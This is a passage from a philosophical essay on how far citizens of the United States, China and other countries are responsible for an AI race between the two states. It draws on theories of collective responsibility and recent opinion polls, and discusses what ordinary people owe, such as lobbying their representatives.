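Pasternak compares acting with others to placing a bet, in which we give up control and accept the result. In *Avia Pasternak, Responsible Citizens, Irresponsible States*, Collins replies that we usually join others to gain control over something we couldn't influence alone. If officials then escape our control, it is less obvious that we agreed to pay for what they do. Collins is also less confident than Pasternak that states can justify charging minorities they have alienated, sometimes by force.

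Pasternak would divide the costs equally among genuine participants only if several other methods fail, including charging people according to blame, which she thinks is almost never practical. It may be more practical in an AI race, because there are few frontier developers and they keep records, but they may not have enough money. If an AI system caused $500 billion of damage abroad and its developer went bankrupt, an equal division among 250 million adults would cost each $2,000. That is a tenth of a year's income for someone earning $20,000 and a trivial amount for a millionaire. Collins suggests progressive taxation as a fairer way to pay in some cases, and it would be fairer here too.

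In *Not in their name* (2019), Holly Lawford-Smith denies that ordinary citizens are culpable for what their state does, because she doesn't think they are part of it. She argues that a group can be a moral agent only if it has a way to reach consistent decisions, sometimes against the wishes of most of its members. A whole population can't do this, since one majority might vote for lower taxes, another for higher spending and a third for a balanced budget. Citizens may share a commitment to something as vague as the rule of law, but not to each policy. So she thinks the state consists of the government and its employees, who in Australia number about 300,000.

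For Lawford-Smith, all state employees share culpability for what the state does, in proportion to their role and influence. On this view, a postal clerk is slightly culpable for her country's AI policy even if she hates it, while a man who campaigns for the country to race isn't culpable as a citizen at all. Lawford-Smith can explain part of this by pointing out that the clerk chose her job and most people don't choose their state. She could also say that the campaigner is to blame for his own campaigning, which seems right and explains why he deserves more criticism than a neighbour who only pays her taxes.

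| Account | Votes against racing | Votes for racing | Takes no interest | Lives in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stilz | Must help repair the harm | Must help repair the harm | Must help repair the harm | Not covered, because the state isn't a democracy |
| Beerbohm | Bears some responsibility, and should protest | Accessory, or coprincipal if he sought an injustice | Accessory through inaction | Not covered, because the account concerns democracies |
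| Pasternak | Shares the cost if her participation is genuine | Shares the cost | Shares the cost if he knowingly takes part | Usually exempt |
| Lawford-Smith | Not culpable | Not culpable as a citizen | Not culpable | Not culpable unless employed by the state |

The accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Lawford-Smith is writing about blame, while Stilz and Pasternak are mostly writing about who must compensate the victims. An opponent of racing could be blameless and still owe a share of the compensation. But nobody could pay compensation after a disaster that killed everyone, so the accounts based on repair also need a duty to prevent the harm. Stilz told Steinhoff that if a state set up no scheme to compensate its victims, its citizens would have a duty to press for one. If they have that duty, it would be strange if they had no duty to press for precautions before a disaster.

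### What people say about the race

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), published in October, reports a September survey of American adults. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64 per cent called the pace of development "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow". About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans chose "too fast". About eight in ten called it "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

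From the 16th to the 18th of the same month, YouGov surveyed 2,051 American adults for CBS News, with a margin of error of 2.5 percentage points. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few people wanted to stop AI completely and that people generally preferred to slow it down. More people wanted the government to restrict AI development than to promote it, but most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China.

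Someone can consistently want AI to slow down and America to stay ahead. Both countries could slow down together, or America could slow down alone and give up only part of its lead. But the two goals conflict if China refuses to slow down and catches up. The 64 per cent who think AI is moving too fast may therefore include many people who would reject unilateral restraint. Pollsters would learn more by asking whether America should limit its largest training runs if China accepted the same limit and inspectors, and then whether it should do so without China's agreement.

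The race endangers many people who live in neither country. In 2025, the Pew Research Center surveyed people in 25 countries about AI. Across those countries, a median of 34 per cent were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 16 per cent were more excited than concerned. A median of 37 per cent trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, and 27 per cent trusted China. These answers make it hard for either government to claim that the world approves of its racing, although the questions weren't about speed.

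### What a poll can show about authorisation

The American polls are good evidence against a government's claim that the public is demanding a race at full speed, but much weaker evidence that citizens haven't authorised the race. On Stilz's view, citizens authorise a democracy because it secures their rights, whatever they think of a particular policy. On Pasternak's view, citizens are authors even of policies they told pollsters they opposed, as the Spaniards did. For Beerbohm, a poll helps show whether voters wanted an unjust policy or merely elected the people who chose it.

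Even polls about people's relationship to the state can be misleading. Pasternak relies partly on surveys that ask people how attached they are to their country. Collins objects that people may feel attached to a country they would leave if they could do so without unreasonable hardship. In one survey, every respondent in Qatar said they felt part of the country. Pasternak doubts what this shows, since Qatar isn't a democracy. A poll in which most Chinese people supported racing would raise the same doubt.

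Elections are also a crude way to authorise an AI policy, because each voter has one ballot to judge the last government and choose the next on every issue at once. The AP-NORC poll found that few Americans thought either major party was better at handling AI, so someone who wanted a slowdown might not have known how to vote for one. Sharma and Monalisa point out in The Indian Express that citizens can vote governments out but have little or no influence over decisions inside frontier AI companies. Governments can still regulate those companies, so the companies' independence is partly a result of what voters and legislators have allowed.

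### Why opposing the race isn't enough

A majority can oppose a race without putting pressure on anyone to stop it. Suppose 1,000 voters divide as in the AP-NORC poll, so that 640 think AI is developing too fast and 80 think it is developing too slowly. If only 3 per cent of the first group but half of the second would change their vote over the issue, a candidate who promises to slow AI down gains about 19 votes and loses 40, and so does better to ignore the majority.

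The 640 voters can change this by telling candidates that the issue affects their vote. Holding an opinion without expressing it to anyone with power does nothing to change the terms of the race, so it can't discharge a duty to help change them. The size of the majority also makes action more likely to succeed, because there are more people to organise, and so weakens the excuse that nobody else would join in.

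Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, expects self-driving trucks to threaten his job. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said, according to the Los Angeles Times. He can't control AI alone, but the example of the bandits and their beans showed that a contribution too small to notice can still count. A campaign of such contributions can sometimes change a law.

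### What a person with little influence owes

A person with little influence can begin by learning enough to have a considered opinion. Beerbohm thinks citizens should form rough principles of justice and test them, if only by reading arguments they disagree with. Supporters of racing have particular reason to do this, because they are backing a policy that endangers other people. They could ask themselves why they believe China would refuse a joint limit, and what would change their minds. Even if they still favour racing, they could support safety tests and a warning system between the two governments, since neither would slow America much.

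A citizen who opposes the race should tell her representative what she wants, preferably a specific policy such as a mandatory wait before companies use new AI models to build better ones. She could also join a group that already works on the issue, which would achieve more than arguing with strangers online. She may have more influence in local politics than in national politics, because new data centres often need planning permission and few people attend the hearings. A taxpayer who has been indifferent to the race can do most of this too, once he notices that there is a problem. Journalists, union leaders and wealthy donors should do more than either of these citizens, because they have more influence.

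The duty has to leave people time for the rest of their lives. Beerbohm accepts that a citizen's tasks shouldn't be too burdensome, and he treats public deliberation as admirable but optional. But he also thinks voters shouldn't rely on shortcuts, such as following a party they trust. Avoiding shortcuts on every issue would be too much to ask. If 20 issues were as serious as AI and each took ten hours a year to understand, a citizen would need 200 hours, or five full working weeks. Most people should be free to choose a few issues and trust others with the rest. Someone who spends her evenings campaigning against malaria hasn't failed in her duty because she does little about AI, though she should give the race some thought before helping to elect someone who promises to pursue it.

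An ordinary citizen does not have to refuse to pay taxes, emigrate or risk her job. Refusing to pay could put her in prison and would barely affect the government's budget. If she emigrated, she would lose much of her influence over the policy she opposed. More drastic action might be admirable if it had a good chance of preventing a catastrophe, but one person rarely has that chance.

A Chinese citizen can reach this limit much sooner, because public opposition may lead to arrest. In *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship*, Arendt treats complete powerlessness as a valid excuse for not taking on political responsibility. Pasternak exempts citizens of non-democratic states unless the state allows a lot of participation, has little repression and keeps people well informed. But not everyone in China is equally powerless. Wong argues that certain citizens of authoritarian states have duties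 to oppose their state's injustices or compensate for them, because of their agency and the way they authorise the state. A professor in Beijing who advises officials could recommend talks with the Americans, or describe a form of inspection that both governments might accept. A factory worker in Chengdu has no comparable opportunity, and it would be unreasonable for an American who has never written to her own senator to criticise his silence.
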